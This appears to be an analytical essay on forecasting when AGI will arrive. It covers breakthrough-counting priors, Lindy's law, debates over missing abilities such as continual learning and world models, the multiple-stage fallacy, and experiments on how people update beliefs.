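To give breakthroughs any weight, a forecaster has to make some assumption about how many AGI needs. Davidson tried this with models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. When he left the number of remaining steps open, the annual chance of AGI started much lower than in his simple model, but after about fifty years the two were within a factor of two of each other. He explained that by then the model allows for the possibility that "only one step remains".

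Davidson got very different results by assuming that a known number of tasks remained, that researchers had been attempting each of them since 1956, and that success at one was no guide to the difficulty of the others. Using Laplace's rule for each task, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The number of tasks at the start made no difference. Even if researchers had completed 997 out of 1,000, the last three would be as hard in the model as if they had completed none. Davidson called this assumption of independence aggressive, and most people who are impressed by a run of breakthroughs would reject it.

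They might instead reason about *N*, the total number of breakthroughs AGI needs. Suppose *k* of them have happened. The chance that the next one is the last is the probability that *N* is *k* + 1, given that it is more than *k*. Whether this chance rises with each breakthrough depends on what they believed about *N* beforehand.

Suppose we were sure that *N* was somewhere from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. The first breakthrough had a 1 in 10 chance of being the last. After six breakthroughs without AGI, only 7, 8, 9 and 10 are left, so the chance for the next is 1 in 4. In this case the intuition is correct, because each breakthrough that doesn't produce AGI makes it likelier that the next one will.

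Suppose instead that every breakthrough has the same 1 in 10 chance of completing AGI. *N* then has a geometric distribution. A person who has seen six breakthroughs without AGI is no closer to it than one who has seen none, just as someone who has rolled a die six times without getting a five is no closer to getting one.

A third person may have no idea whether AGI needs three breakthroughs or three hundred. A simple way to express this is

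P(*N* = *n*) = 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)),

which is 1/2 for one breakthrough, 1/6 for two, 1/12 for three and so on. Since 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) equals 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1), the probabilities of all numbers above *k* add up to 1/(*k* + 1). The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large numbers keep a substantial probability. There is still a 1% chance that AGI needs more than 99 breakthroughs. The chance that the next one is the last is

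[1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2))] / [1/(*k* + 1)] = 1/(*k* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule again, with breakthroughs in place of years. Each breakthrough that doesn't bring AGI counts as another failure, which lowers the chance that the next one will. Davidson's more general formula allows a heavy-tailed prior with a lower starting chance, such as 1 in 10.

| Belief about how many breakthroughs AGI needs | Chance that the first is the last | After three | After six | After nine |
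|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10, equally likely | 1/10 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Geometric | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Heavy tail, starting at 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/8 | 1/11 |
| Heavy tail, starting at 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/13 | 1/16 | 1/19 |

The top row ends in certainty, which should make us suspicious of it. Few people who guess that AGI needs at most ten breakthroughs would be certain, after nine had failed to bring it, that the tenth would. They probably give some weight to other views. Suppose someone starts by giving equal weight to the top and bottom rows. The probability they assign to the next breakthrough being the last begins at 10%, then rises to 14% after six breakthroughs and 21% after nine. If the tenth also fails to bring AGI, it drops to 5%, because the theory that ten would be enough has been ruled out. So a person can have good reasons to grow steadily more confident with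 each advance, and then have to abandon most of that confidence at once.

The belief that AGI requires only a few breakthroughs needs separate evidence. An engineer building a bridge has a plan, so finishing the foundations leaves one stage fewer. If AI researchers had an agreed list of the abilities that AGI needs and current AI lacks, a breakthrough that supplied one of them would shorten the list in the same way. A breakthrough that supplied an unlisted ability would leave the list as long as before and suggest that it was incomplete. The occurrence of another breakthrough is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think the next will be the last.

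### How fast the steps come

Even a small chance that the next breakthrough is the last can matter if breakthroughs come quickly. If *k* have occurred in *T* years, the average rate is *k*/*T* a year. Multiplying that by the heavy-tailed chance of 1/(*k* + 2) gives a hazard rate of about

*k*/((*k* + 2)*T*) a year.

Suppose there have been six breakthroughs in 70 years. The hazard is then 6/(8 × 70), or about 1.07% a year. With twelve, it would be 1.22%. It could not exceed 1/70, or 1.43%, however many we counted, because each additional breakthrough raises the rate but lowers the chance that any one of them is the last. Laplace's rule gives almost exactly the same annual chance, 1/70, after 70 years of failure. So under a heavy-tailed belief, a long list of past breakthroughs leads to almost the same estimate as counting the years alone.

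A change of pace has much more effect. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander lists the landmark discoveries that led to today's language models: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017, the network design behind these models), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before answering (2024). That is six landmarks in about 70 years, or one every 12 years, but three of them came in the 14 years after 2010.

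The table below uses this list to illustrate how the pace of landmarks combines with a forecaster's belief about whether the next one will be AGI. It is not a forecast, and Alexander did not make the calculation. It assumes that six landmarks have occurred, that more keep arriving at random at the stated average rate, and that the forecaster revises this belief each time one arrives without AGI.

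| Belief about how many landmarks AGI needs | Chance of AGI within ten years at six per 70 years | At three per 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10, equally likely | 21% | 51% |
| Geometric, 1 in 10 each time | 8% | 19% |
| Heavy tail, starting at 1/2 | 10% | a little over 21% |

In every row, the estimate is more than twice as high at the fast pace as at the slow one. Replacing the heavy tail with a maximum of ten raises it by about as much.

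The pace is easy to exaggerate. A count that starts in 2010 because a landmark happened then must exclude that landmark, as Sevilla and Erdil explain. The calculation does exclude it, but it also ends the period in 2024, when the latest landmark arrived. Extending the period to 2026 gives three landmarks in 16 years and lowers the heavy-tailed estimate to about 19%.

The Median Group built an interactive model of AI timelines that also counts insights. The group assumed that progress depends on fundamental advances in understanding that let AI systems do more with the same resources. It wanted to separate new ideas from the effects of bigger computers because it believed computing power alone would not be enough.

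Epoch AI relates the model to methods that estimate what fraction of the work is done. If we knew that fraction, we could calculate the remaining time from the pace of insights. For example, if six insights made up 60% of the total, four would be left, and they would take about 19 years at the recent pace or 47 years at the long-run pace.

But nobody knows what fraction of the necessary insights these six make up, and allowing for that uncertainty produces a heavy tail again. The total is six divided by the fraction. If the fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is a 1/7 chance that it is at least 6/7, in which case AGI needs at most one more insight. That is close to the 1/8 from the heavy-tailed formula. There is also a 1/10 chance that the fraction is less than 1/10, in which case AGI needs more than sixty insights in total.

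### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

Alexander's post answers people who say that language models can never become AGI, that AGI therefore needs a new paradigm, and that it must therefore be too far off to worry about. He accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument and attacks the third. He says the expected wait depends on how different the new paradigm has to be. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun, for example, rejects language models but not deep learning, so on LeCun's view AGI and today's chatbots would both have developed from deep learning, which is fairly recent.

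Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long in the future as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so an advance as big as that should take about sixteen. He gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within five.

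Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the same figures. After *T* years of waiting, the chance of a success within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). This is 50% when *t* = *T*, which is Lindy's law, and 25% when *t* is a third of *T*. For an advance like the transformer, where *T* is nine, the chance would reach 25% in three years and 53% in ten. For one like deep learning, where *T* is sixteen, it would reach 25% in a little over five years and 38% in ten.

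These numbers depend on reading the law as a statement about the median wait. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines it by the average instead. If *X* is the total lifetime and *L* the age so far, the law is

E[*X* − *L* | *X* ≥ *L*] = *aL*,

where *a* is a constant. Let S(*L*) be the chance of lasting at least *L*. The left-hand side is the integral of S from *L* to infinity, divided by S(*L*). Multiplying both sides by S(*L*) and differentiating gives −S = *a*S + *aL*S′, and the solution is that S(*L*) is proportional to *L* to the power −(1 + 1/*a*). When *a* is 1, so that the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance of surviving to twice the present age is only 1 in 4. An average wait of nine years would then mean a 25% chance of a new transformer within about a year and five months, half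 of Alexander's three years. The average is high because a few waits are extremely long.

Neither version always holds. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of a similar rule proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, explains that such rules suit cases in which we have no idea of the time scale. When we know the scale, as with a human life or a kitchen timer set for 30 minutes, present age is a bad guide to how much longer something will last. For example, we don't expect a 90-year-old to live to 180. Even human institutions have a rough scale, since their leaders and supporters change with each generation. AI research may have time scales too, such as the length of a career or the time it takes to build new hardware, so a rule meant for cases with no known scale may not apply to it.

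Davidson was also suspicious of such reasoning, because it tends to make the expected wait too short. If a new building has stood for a month, we don't expect it to last only one more month, because we know most buildings last for decades. The rule becomes reasonable once something has lasted much longer than we first expected. It is hard to say whether a nine-year gap between major advances in a science is long enough to qualify.

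Alexander's own list shows how far the actual wait can be from the rule's estimate. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given an even chance of another landmark within ten years, but the next one, deep learning, came 33 years later. In 2016, six years after deep learning, it would have given an even chance of another within six years, and the transformer came the next year.

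Alexander considers the objection that the easiest discoveries come first, which would make each new paradigm harder to find. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast and will soon have AI systems helping. He therefore regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Davidson's model of research effort supports the claim that the pace stays roughly constant. If every 1% increase in accumulated research has the same chance of success, steady exponential growth in the number of researchers produces the same number of trials each year. Advances would come faster only if the growth rate increased, so the upper bound depends on Alexander being right about what AI systems will contribute.

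Another objection is that a new paradigm takes years to become useful, as the transformer did in the five years before ChatGPT. Alexander answers that developers spent most of that time building bigger models, and that the computers needed for large models now exist. A company that believed in a new method in 2030 could quickly use it to train a model the size of a human brain. He also suspects that companies already have alternative methods but won't risk pursuing them while language models keep improving with scale. If so, a new paradigm hasn't arrived partly because companies haven't needed one, and partly because one is hard to find.

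### Would one more be enough?

Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs another paradigm shift should still put the chance of AGI within three to five years at 25%. But he calculates the chance of a new paradigm as important as the transformer or deep learning. To treat that as the chance of AGI, he has to assume that one more such advance would be enough.

The assumption makes a large difference. If advances arrive at an unknown constant rate, as in Sevilla and Erdil's model, the chance of at least *m* of them within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*) raised to the power *m*. For advances like the transformer, this gives the following results.

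| Advances still needed | Chance that they all arrive within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 53% |
| Two | 6% | 28% |
| Three | 1.6% | 15% |

Someone who has no idea how many advances are needed can average over the possible numbers. With the heavy-tailed belief, and counting Alexander's six landmarks as advances of the same size, the chance that all the necessary advances arrive is about 4% within three years and about 11% within ten. The ten-year figure is close to the 12% estimate from counting years alone.

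The premise is fair to use against some of the people Alexander has in mind, because anyone who says that AGI needs "a new paradigm", in the singular, has conceded that one would be enough. They can't then reject the calculation because more might be needed. His argument is also partly about scale. If a new paradigm takes over where language models stop and keeps improving at the same rate, the best forecast is still an extension of the present trend, even if the paradigm doesn't produce AGI on arrival. But that assumes the new paradigm won't stall too. On his own list, two more landmarks followed the transformer within seven years, and someone who had declared in 2017 that it was the last one needed would have been wrong. The calculation does at least support his complaint about the word "therefore". Even someone who thinks AGI needs two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer should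 give a 28% chance that both will arrive within ten years, which is too high to dismiss AGI as a distant prospect.

### Who decides what counts as a landmark?

The number of steps also depends on who compiles the list. Alexander was tracing the ancestry of language models, so he left out heuristic search and expert systems, which each dominated AI for years. He also left out the practical method researchers found in the 1980s for training hidden layers, though the multi-layer perceptron was of little use without it. Yet he included chatbots trained on human feedback, which many researchers would call an improvement to the transformer rather than a discovery on the same level.

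People remember recent advances in more detail than old ones, and a list that includes small recent steps but only large early ones will appear to show acceleration even if there was none. If we count the last two landmarks as refinements of the transformer, four landmarks remain, with only one since 2010. The heavy-tailed estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years then falls from 19% to about 10%.

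Splitting every landmark in two has much less effect. With twelve landmarks in total and six since 2010, the chance is about 21%. The rate doubles, but each smaller step is about half as likely to be the last. The size of the steps we count therefore matters little, as long as we use the same size throughout. An enthusiast who counts every new product since 2022 but only one or two advances from the 1980s will conclude that AGI is approaching fast, while a sceptic who counts nothing smaller than deep learning will conclude that almost nothing has happened since 2010.

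It would help to have a definition of an insight that people can apply without knowing what came next. The Median Group's definition is one candidate. Under it, an advance is an insight if it lets a system do more with the same resources, which researchers can measure. Training a much larger model with an old method therefore does not count. But the measurements do not always show that progress came from a few major insights. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis which found that better methods had reduced the computing power needed for a given score on a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is five or six halvings, which could equally have come from two or three major insights or from several hundred minor ones.

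## Is one more insight what is missing?

Researchers disagree about which abilities AI still lacks, so they have no agreed estimate of how many insights remain. Some name one or two missing pieces, while others think that many are missing or that nobody can know how many. Greg Brockman of OpenAI expects text models to reach AGI, and people who share his view think that larger models and better engineering will be enough. A few critics reject the question because they don't think AGI is a threshold that anything could cross.

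### Continual learning

Continual learning, or learning on the job, often appears on such lists. A language model learns during training, when software adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. The developer then stops adjusting the weights and releases the model. From then on, the model can use new information only while it is in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. A bookkeeper who learns that a client always pays late will remember it next month, and after a year she will be better at her job. A language model needs a note about the client each time, and after a year of such notes its weights are unchanged.

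Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated how much limits like this matter in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski's example is Anthropic's model Claude playing the computer game Pokémon. Claude often had to replace its record of the game with a summary to free up space, so it got stuck in loops and could not tell that it was stuck.

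Longer context windows and better notes may be enough for many jobs. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the surrounding software preserved its hidden reasoning, with no change to its weights. But those games are short compared with a career, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that even continual changes to a model's weights wouldn't be enough. People can form a new concept from a few experiences and rework it when it doesn't fit, and he doesn't expect current training methods to produce that ability. He predicted that in the next few years no language model trained on 300 times less data than the leading models would match them, and later thought that 1,000 or 3,000 times would have been a better figure.

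Demski replied with the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a human learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, these models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen objected that today's models perform much better. Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets, and that he had once thought even GPT-2's level was impossible with so little text. The challenge is good evidence that language models can learn more efficiently than they usually do, but much weaker evidence that they can learn as efficiently as people.

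### World models

A world model is an internal model of how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. A system with a good world model can compare the likely results of several plans before acting. AlphaZero did not have to learn one for chess, because the rules specify exactly which position follows each move. Nobody can write down such rules for a kitchen or a company, so a system that plans there has to learn a world model.

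Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of this approach. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, recommends systems that predict a compact description of the world instead of every pixel or word. When someone knocks a glass off a table, for example, such a system only needs to predict that the glass will fall and probably break. Where each splinter lands is mostly chance, so trying to predict it would waste effort.

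They also repeat LeCun's argument that models which write one word at a time will fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If the chance of an error at each step is *e*, the chance of completing *n* steps correctly is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, a task of 10,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. At 0.01%, the same task succeeds 37% of the time. Ordinary improvements that made errors ten times rarer could therefore quickly make long tasks possible without a new idea.

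Language models have learned a good deal about consequences from text, including things that LeCun said in 2022 they never would. It is less clear that they know enough to plan well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Rob Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs made an AI system the manager. The system hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. A manager who had thought ahead to the eggs' arrival would have seen the problem, but inexperience might explain the order just as well as the lack of a world model.

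Even LeCun and his co-authors reject the idea of "one paradigm to rule them all." They expect fast learning to need several kinds of model working together, and they do not present world models as the only thing still missing.

The human brain provides a better argument that one idea could be enough. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a similar structure throughout, and the plan for the whole brain fits into the human genome. With this one design, people went from hunting and gathering to building rockets. Some researchers conclude that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet. If they are right, language models could be a dead end and AGI could still arrive soon. But a simple idea can take a long time to find, and neuroscientists have been looking for this one for decades.

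### How many ideas are missing?

Benson-Tilsen thinks that general intelligence probably needs several ideas about algorithms that nobody has had yet. His *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as something that can affect the world as greatly as humanity has, and in the same way, by working out how to work things out. Demski also used a demanding standard, forecasting systems that can do almost anything better than people can. Both would presumably give higher probabilities for AI that only matches people at most cognitive tasks.

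Benson-Tilsen argues that a computer does not by default contain the ideas that a mind needs, just as a pile of steel does not turn into a bridge by chance. Evolution found these ideas through an enormous search in which whole lifetimes provided the feedback, whereas most of the feedback in AI training comes from short tasks. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have found all or most of these ideas. He concludes that we should be very uncertain how long the rest will take and should spread our probabilities over many years.

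The obvious reply is that language models can already do a great deal, but Benson-Tilsen thinks that people draw only half of the right conclusion from this. When a model does something surprising, he thinks we should conclude both that the model is more intelligent than we expected and that the task required less general intelligence than we assumed. In terms of the likelihood ratio, he is saying that such a success was fairly probable even if AGI is far away. He compares people who extend the trend to someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two, four and eight, and predicts that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but engineers had to invent other technologies to achieve this.

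Demski was more impressed by how quickly companies had changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people write down in large quantities. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained on people's judgements of answers, so the limit became what people can recognise as good. In 2024 OpenAI added training on problems whose answers software can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The limit is then what software can check, which in some fields is far beyond what any person can do.

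Someone who attended a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Demski had a plausible answer to each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen raised, the attendee said, but after several rounds he should have expected others that nobody had thought of. Demski accepted that there might be more, but replied that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like, and that AI systems might become good enough to help them before every shortcoming was gone.

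He became less confident when he went through the next few years step by step. Changes of method as large as the two he had described came only about once every two years. For an explosive acceleration of AI research to begin before 2030, either one or two more such changes would have to be enough, or making models larger would have to be enough by itself before the money ran out. He lowered his estimate from about 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen's estimate was about 1% or 0.5%.

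Demski also suspected that "creativity", which Benson-Tilsen thought language models mostly lacked, could come to mean whatever AI cannot yet do. Benson-Tilsen named some things he did not expect language models to do in the next few years, such as doing insightful science on their own and producing many new concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. People could still disagree about whether a given result counts against these predictions. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture in geometry, but according to Wiblin, all the ingredients of the disproof were already somewhere in the mathematical literature.

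### Useful agents without the missing pieces

In the autumn of 2025, many people in the industry were discussing the shortcomings of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with many steps by themselves. According to Wiblin, popular interviews had spread the view that AI would not do significant jobs until it was a hundred times more reliable, learned continually, grew up as animals do, or had some other major improvement in design. That October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade. Two months later he had changed his mind, and tens of thousands of programmers were praising agents based on Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5. As far as Wiblin could tell, there had been "literally no progress" on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning and world models. Wiblin attributes the improvement to more data, more computing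 power and reinforcement learning, which here means training on problems that software can check.

This is good evidence for people who think nothing fundamental is missing. But reliability was also on the list of blockers, and it improved. By Wiblin's own account, agents became useful when the chance of a mistake at each step fell low enough for long tasks to succeed, as the formula for accumulating errors predicts. Critics who named reliability had found a real obstacle, but they were wrong to think that overcoming it would take a major new idea or many years.

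Someone who says that a missing ability blocks AGI is claiming that current systems lack it, that more training of the same kind won't supply it, and that nothing else can substitute for it. The coding agents are evidence mainly against the last claim, because an agent that can reread a program and its own notes can continue last week's work without remembering it.

How much confidence we should lose in the lists depends on what the people who wrote them expected. Suppose someone was 80% sure that AGI needs continual learning. They gave useful coding agents a 50% chance of arriving without continual learning if AGI needs it, and a 90% chance if AGI doesn't. (The numbers here and in the calculations below are invented.) When the agents arrive without it, the odds that AGI needs continual learning fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, so this person should still be 69% sure. If the 50% had been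 10%, they should now be 31% sure.

Programming also suits current training methods unusually well, because software can test whether a program works. Wiblin says nobody outside the companies knows how far the gains carry over to work where feedback is slow or ambiguous. He still thinks AGI may need abilities that current models mostly lack, such as original insight and learning from few examples. On AA-Briefcase, a test based on a month of work in fields such as product management, the best model in summer 2026 fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. After reviewing the year's evidence, Wiblin moved his forecast of AGI forward by only about one year.

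Hardly anyone in this debate relies on scale alone. Demski expected the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow 568-fold in the five years to July 2030. If nothing else changed, he would have given superhuman AI no more than a 10% chance of arriving by then. Any higher estimate has to assume better methods, and part of the disagreement over whether AGI needs another insight is about which improvements count as insights. Scott Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes models that reason at length before answering, but someone who thinks that engineering is enough can describe those models as the result of more training of a slightly different kind.

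### What if AGI has not come by 2030?

Demski expects the annual chance of very powerful AI to "plummet" if it has not arrived by about 2030. Companies have been increasing the computing power of their largest training runs about 3.5-fold each year, and he thinks they will soon lack the money, electricity and time to continue. Wiblin also expects progress to slow around then. AI companies have grown so fast partly by taking over chip production from phones, games and ordinary computers, and by 2030 they will already be using a huge share of that production.

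Benson-Tilsen found the sharp drop hard to understand. AGI might need a tiny change in the algorithms, a few changes or a great many, so he saw no reason to expect it either after one more increase in scale or only after decades. If we are unsure how much is missing, the annual chance of AGI should decline gradually. Demski answered that the sudden part of the drop came from the limit on resources, and that learning from failure would lower the estimate more smoothly.

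A small model shows that these are separate effects. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the current approach can lead to AGI. If it can, it has a 25% chance of doing so each year while computing power keeps growing quickly. Otherwise, AGI needs new ideas, and the chance of reaching it is 3% a year. Each year without AGI makes it less likely that the current approach can work.

| Year, if AGI has not yet arrived | Chance that the current approach can work | Chance of AGI that year |
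|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 37% | 11% |
| 5 | 26% | 9% |
| 6, if fast growth continues | 22% | 8% |
| 6, if fast growth has ended | 22% | 3% |

The last row assumes that, if the current approach can work, slower growth cuts the annual chance from 25% to 5%. Each further year of failure alone lowers the chance of AGI by only a percentage point or two. The end of fast growth cuts it by more than half at once, though the drop would be more gradual if growth slowed over several years.

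The 3% annual chance could change too. If language models disappointed their developers, many talented people would look for alternatives, with far more computing power than earlier researchers had. That would raise the chance, unless investors had lost interest in AI altogether. Anyone forecasting a collapse after 2030 therefore needs a view on both language models and what researchers would do next.

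### Multiplying the steps

Some people expect every advance to be the last one needed, while others list so many requirements that AGI seems almost impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, calls this second mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many steps that all have to happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny overall probability.

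For example, a sceptic might say that AGI needs better planning, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, the ability to handle unfamiliar situations, and much greater reliability. If each has a 50% chance of being ready within ten years, the chance that all six will be ready seems to be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

That calculation treats the six problems as independent, but their solutions probably depend on some of the same causes. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each problem has a 90% chance of being solved within ten years if it goes well and a 10% chance if it goes badly. Each problem still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of solving all six is now 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%. Once researchers have solved five, research is almost certainly going well, so the sixth has about a 90% chance. The sceptic multiplied by 50% at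 every step, which ignores that each success makes the remaining ones more likely.

The coding agents are a reason to doubt another of the sceptic's assumptions, that AGI needs everything on the list. The table shows what happens if each item has only a 60% chance of being necessary.

| Assumptions | Chance that everything AGI needs is ready within ten years |
|---|---|
| All six necessary, independent | 1.6% |
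| Each 60% likely to be necessary, independent | 12% |
| All six necessary, common cause | 27% |
| Each 60% likely to be necessary, common cause | 35% |

In every row, each problem has a 50% chance of being solved within ten years, yet the highest answer is more than twenty times the lowest. Davidson's low estimates for several remaining tasks also depended on treating the tasks as independent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If AGI really needs six things, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, and someone who imagines its arrival as a single event can easily forget how much has to go right. Listing the steps also lets two people find out where they disagree. Joe Carlsmith multiplied conditional probabilities to get his 5% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and he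 found the problem with it by asking whether he could believe what it implied.

A list can also be too short. If there is a 50% chance that AGI needs something not on the list that will take more than ten years, the 35% in the last row falls to about 17%. Optimists can commit the same fallacy in reverse by listing ways AGI could arrive. Suppose there are three, each with a 70% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 34%, so AGI looks 66% likely. But if all three depend on language models, and language models cannot do what is needed, all three will fail.

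### No finish line

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, think the search for a last step is misguided. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they argue that AGI is not a clear threshold or one that anyone can act on, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over the long term, not on sudden breakthroughs. A hospital that gets access to a better model, for example, still has to connect it to patient records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes.

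Goldfeder and colleagues object to the idea of generality itself. They argue that people seem general only because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can play much better, so he is good only by human standards. When LeCun made an earlier version of this argument, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers a brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

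They may be right about this, but it wouldn't change most forecasts. A machine that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human would be just as remarkable if human abilities turned out to be a small and peculiar set. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. But a system counts as AGI if it matches people at the tasks people do, even if it isn't the best possible system for any of them. It could even consist of specialised parts, the kind of design they favour.

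In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, as well as learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. Because speed is a matter of degree, there would be no single test that a company could claim to have passed. But their definition still contains a threshold, since a system either can or cannot learn to outdo people at everything they do. That threshold is in some ways higher than the one for AGI, and people could still ask whether one more insight would be enough to reach it.

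The point about the spread of AI is harder to answer, because it concerns what people want a forecast for. A correct forecast of the year in which AGI first runs in a laboratory could badly mislead an employer who wants to know when office work will change, but someone worried about what the system might do inside the laboratory would need it.

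## How have people and forecasters changed their estimates after breakthroughs?

Bayes' rule specifies how far evidence should move an estimate. Psychologists and economists have measured how far people actually move theirs, in experiments where the right answer can be calculated.

### Experiments with urns, cards and basketball

In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), a computer drew red and blue balls from one of two urns. It always started with a mostly red urn, but before each draw it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew how different the urns were and how likely a switch was. In some rounds the urns were 60% one colour and 40% the other, so each ball gave little information about which urn was in use. In other rounds the split was 90 to 10. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from about 2% to 20%.

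How much a blue ball raises the probability of a switch therefore depends on the mix of balls in the urns and on how likely a switch was to begin with. With 60–40 urns and a 2.5% chance of a switch, a blue ball on the first draw raises the probability to only about 4%, and it takes seven blue balls in a row to make a switch more likely than not. With 90–10 urns and a 20% chance of a switch, the first blue ball raises the probability to 69%.

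In one study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct answer. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. They started too early with the noisiest urns and the rarest switches, when the probability of a switch was on average only 11%, about what two blue balls in a row would justify. They waited too long with the most informative urns and the most frequent switches, until the probability was 90%.

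In another study, Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct probability that a switch had occurred was nearly the same. It is about 41% for three reds followed by three blues, drawn from 60–40 urns with a 5% chance of a switch per draw. It is also about 41% for red, red, blue, red, blue, red, drawn from 80–20 urns with a 15% chance per draw. Only the first sequence looks like a change, and participants gave higher estimates when the balls suggested a change than when the urns and the switching rate did. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect" because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the process that produced it.

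The finding concerns where people overreact more, not whether they overreact in general. When 40 participants gave probabilities instead of predicting colours, they adjusted them too little in 11 of 12 conditions, especially when the urns were informative and switches were frequent. Practice helped somewhat at first, but the error lasted throughout the session.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) removed the possibility of a switch and varied only the strength of the evidence. They showed 500 people one card from either a green or a purple deck, each equally likely. If 51% of the purple deck and 49% of the green deck were diamonds, seeing a diamond should have raised the probability of purple from 50% to 51%. Participants treated very weak evidence like this as about twice as strong as it was, and very strong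 evidence as about two-thirds as strong. Someone who should have moved from 50% to 95% would typically have moved only to about 88%.

Their explanation is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but not how strong it is, so they treat most evidence as moderately strong. They found the same pattern when they asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances of winning before and after a basket. The fans changed their estimates too much in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and too little in the fourth.

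For the cards, the average response fits the formula perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76, where *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Perceived and true strength are equal at a ratio of about 1.8, so on average people overreact to weaker evidence and underreact to stronger evidence. If people responded to AI news in the same way, which nobody has shown, someone with a 10% estimate who saw an advance with a ratio of 1.5 would move to 14.8%, when the correct figure is 14.3%. After an advance with a ratio of 8, they would move to 34%, when the correct figure is 47%.

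The error from one weak piece of news is tiny, but these errors can accumulate. Ten independent pieces of news, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should raise an estimate from 10% to 22%. A person who overreacted to each one by the amount the formula predicts would reach 33%.

### Which experiment is AI news like?

Most announcements about AI are probably weak evidence about AGI, because advances are likely whether or not AGI is near, and many have a common cause. The change people are looking for is also rare, since no previous year has brought AGI. This situation resembles the urn experiments with noisy signals and rare switches, where people see a change too soon. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) also predict overreaction when signals are noisy and the situation is complex.

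But someone who believes AI is changing fast would say that it resembles the other urns. If new methods now arrive every couple of years and the latest results are good evidence of whether AGI is near or far, we should expect from the experiments that people will respond too slowly. Participants could see the composition of the urns on the screen, but nobody can look up how informative AI news is, and people disagree about it. Until we know, we can't use the experiments to tell whether the public is overreacting.

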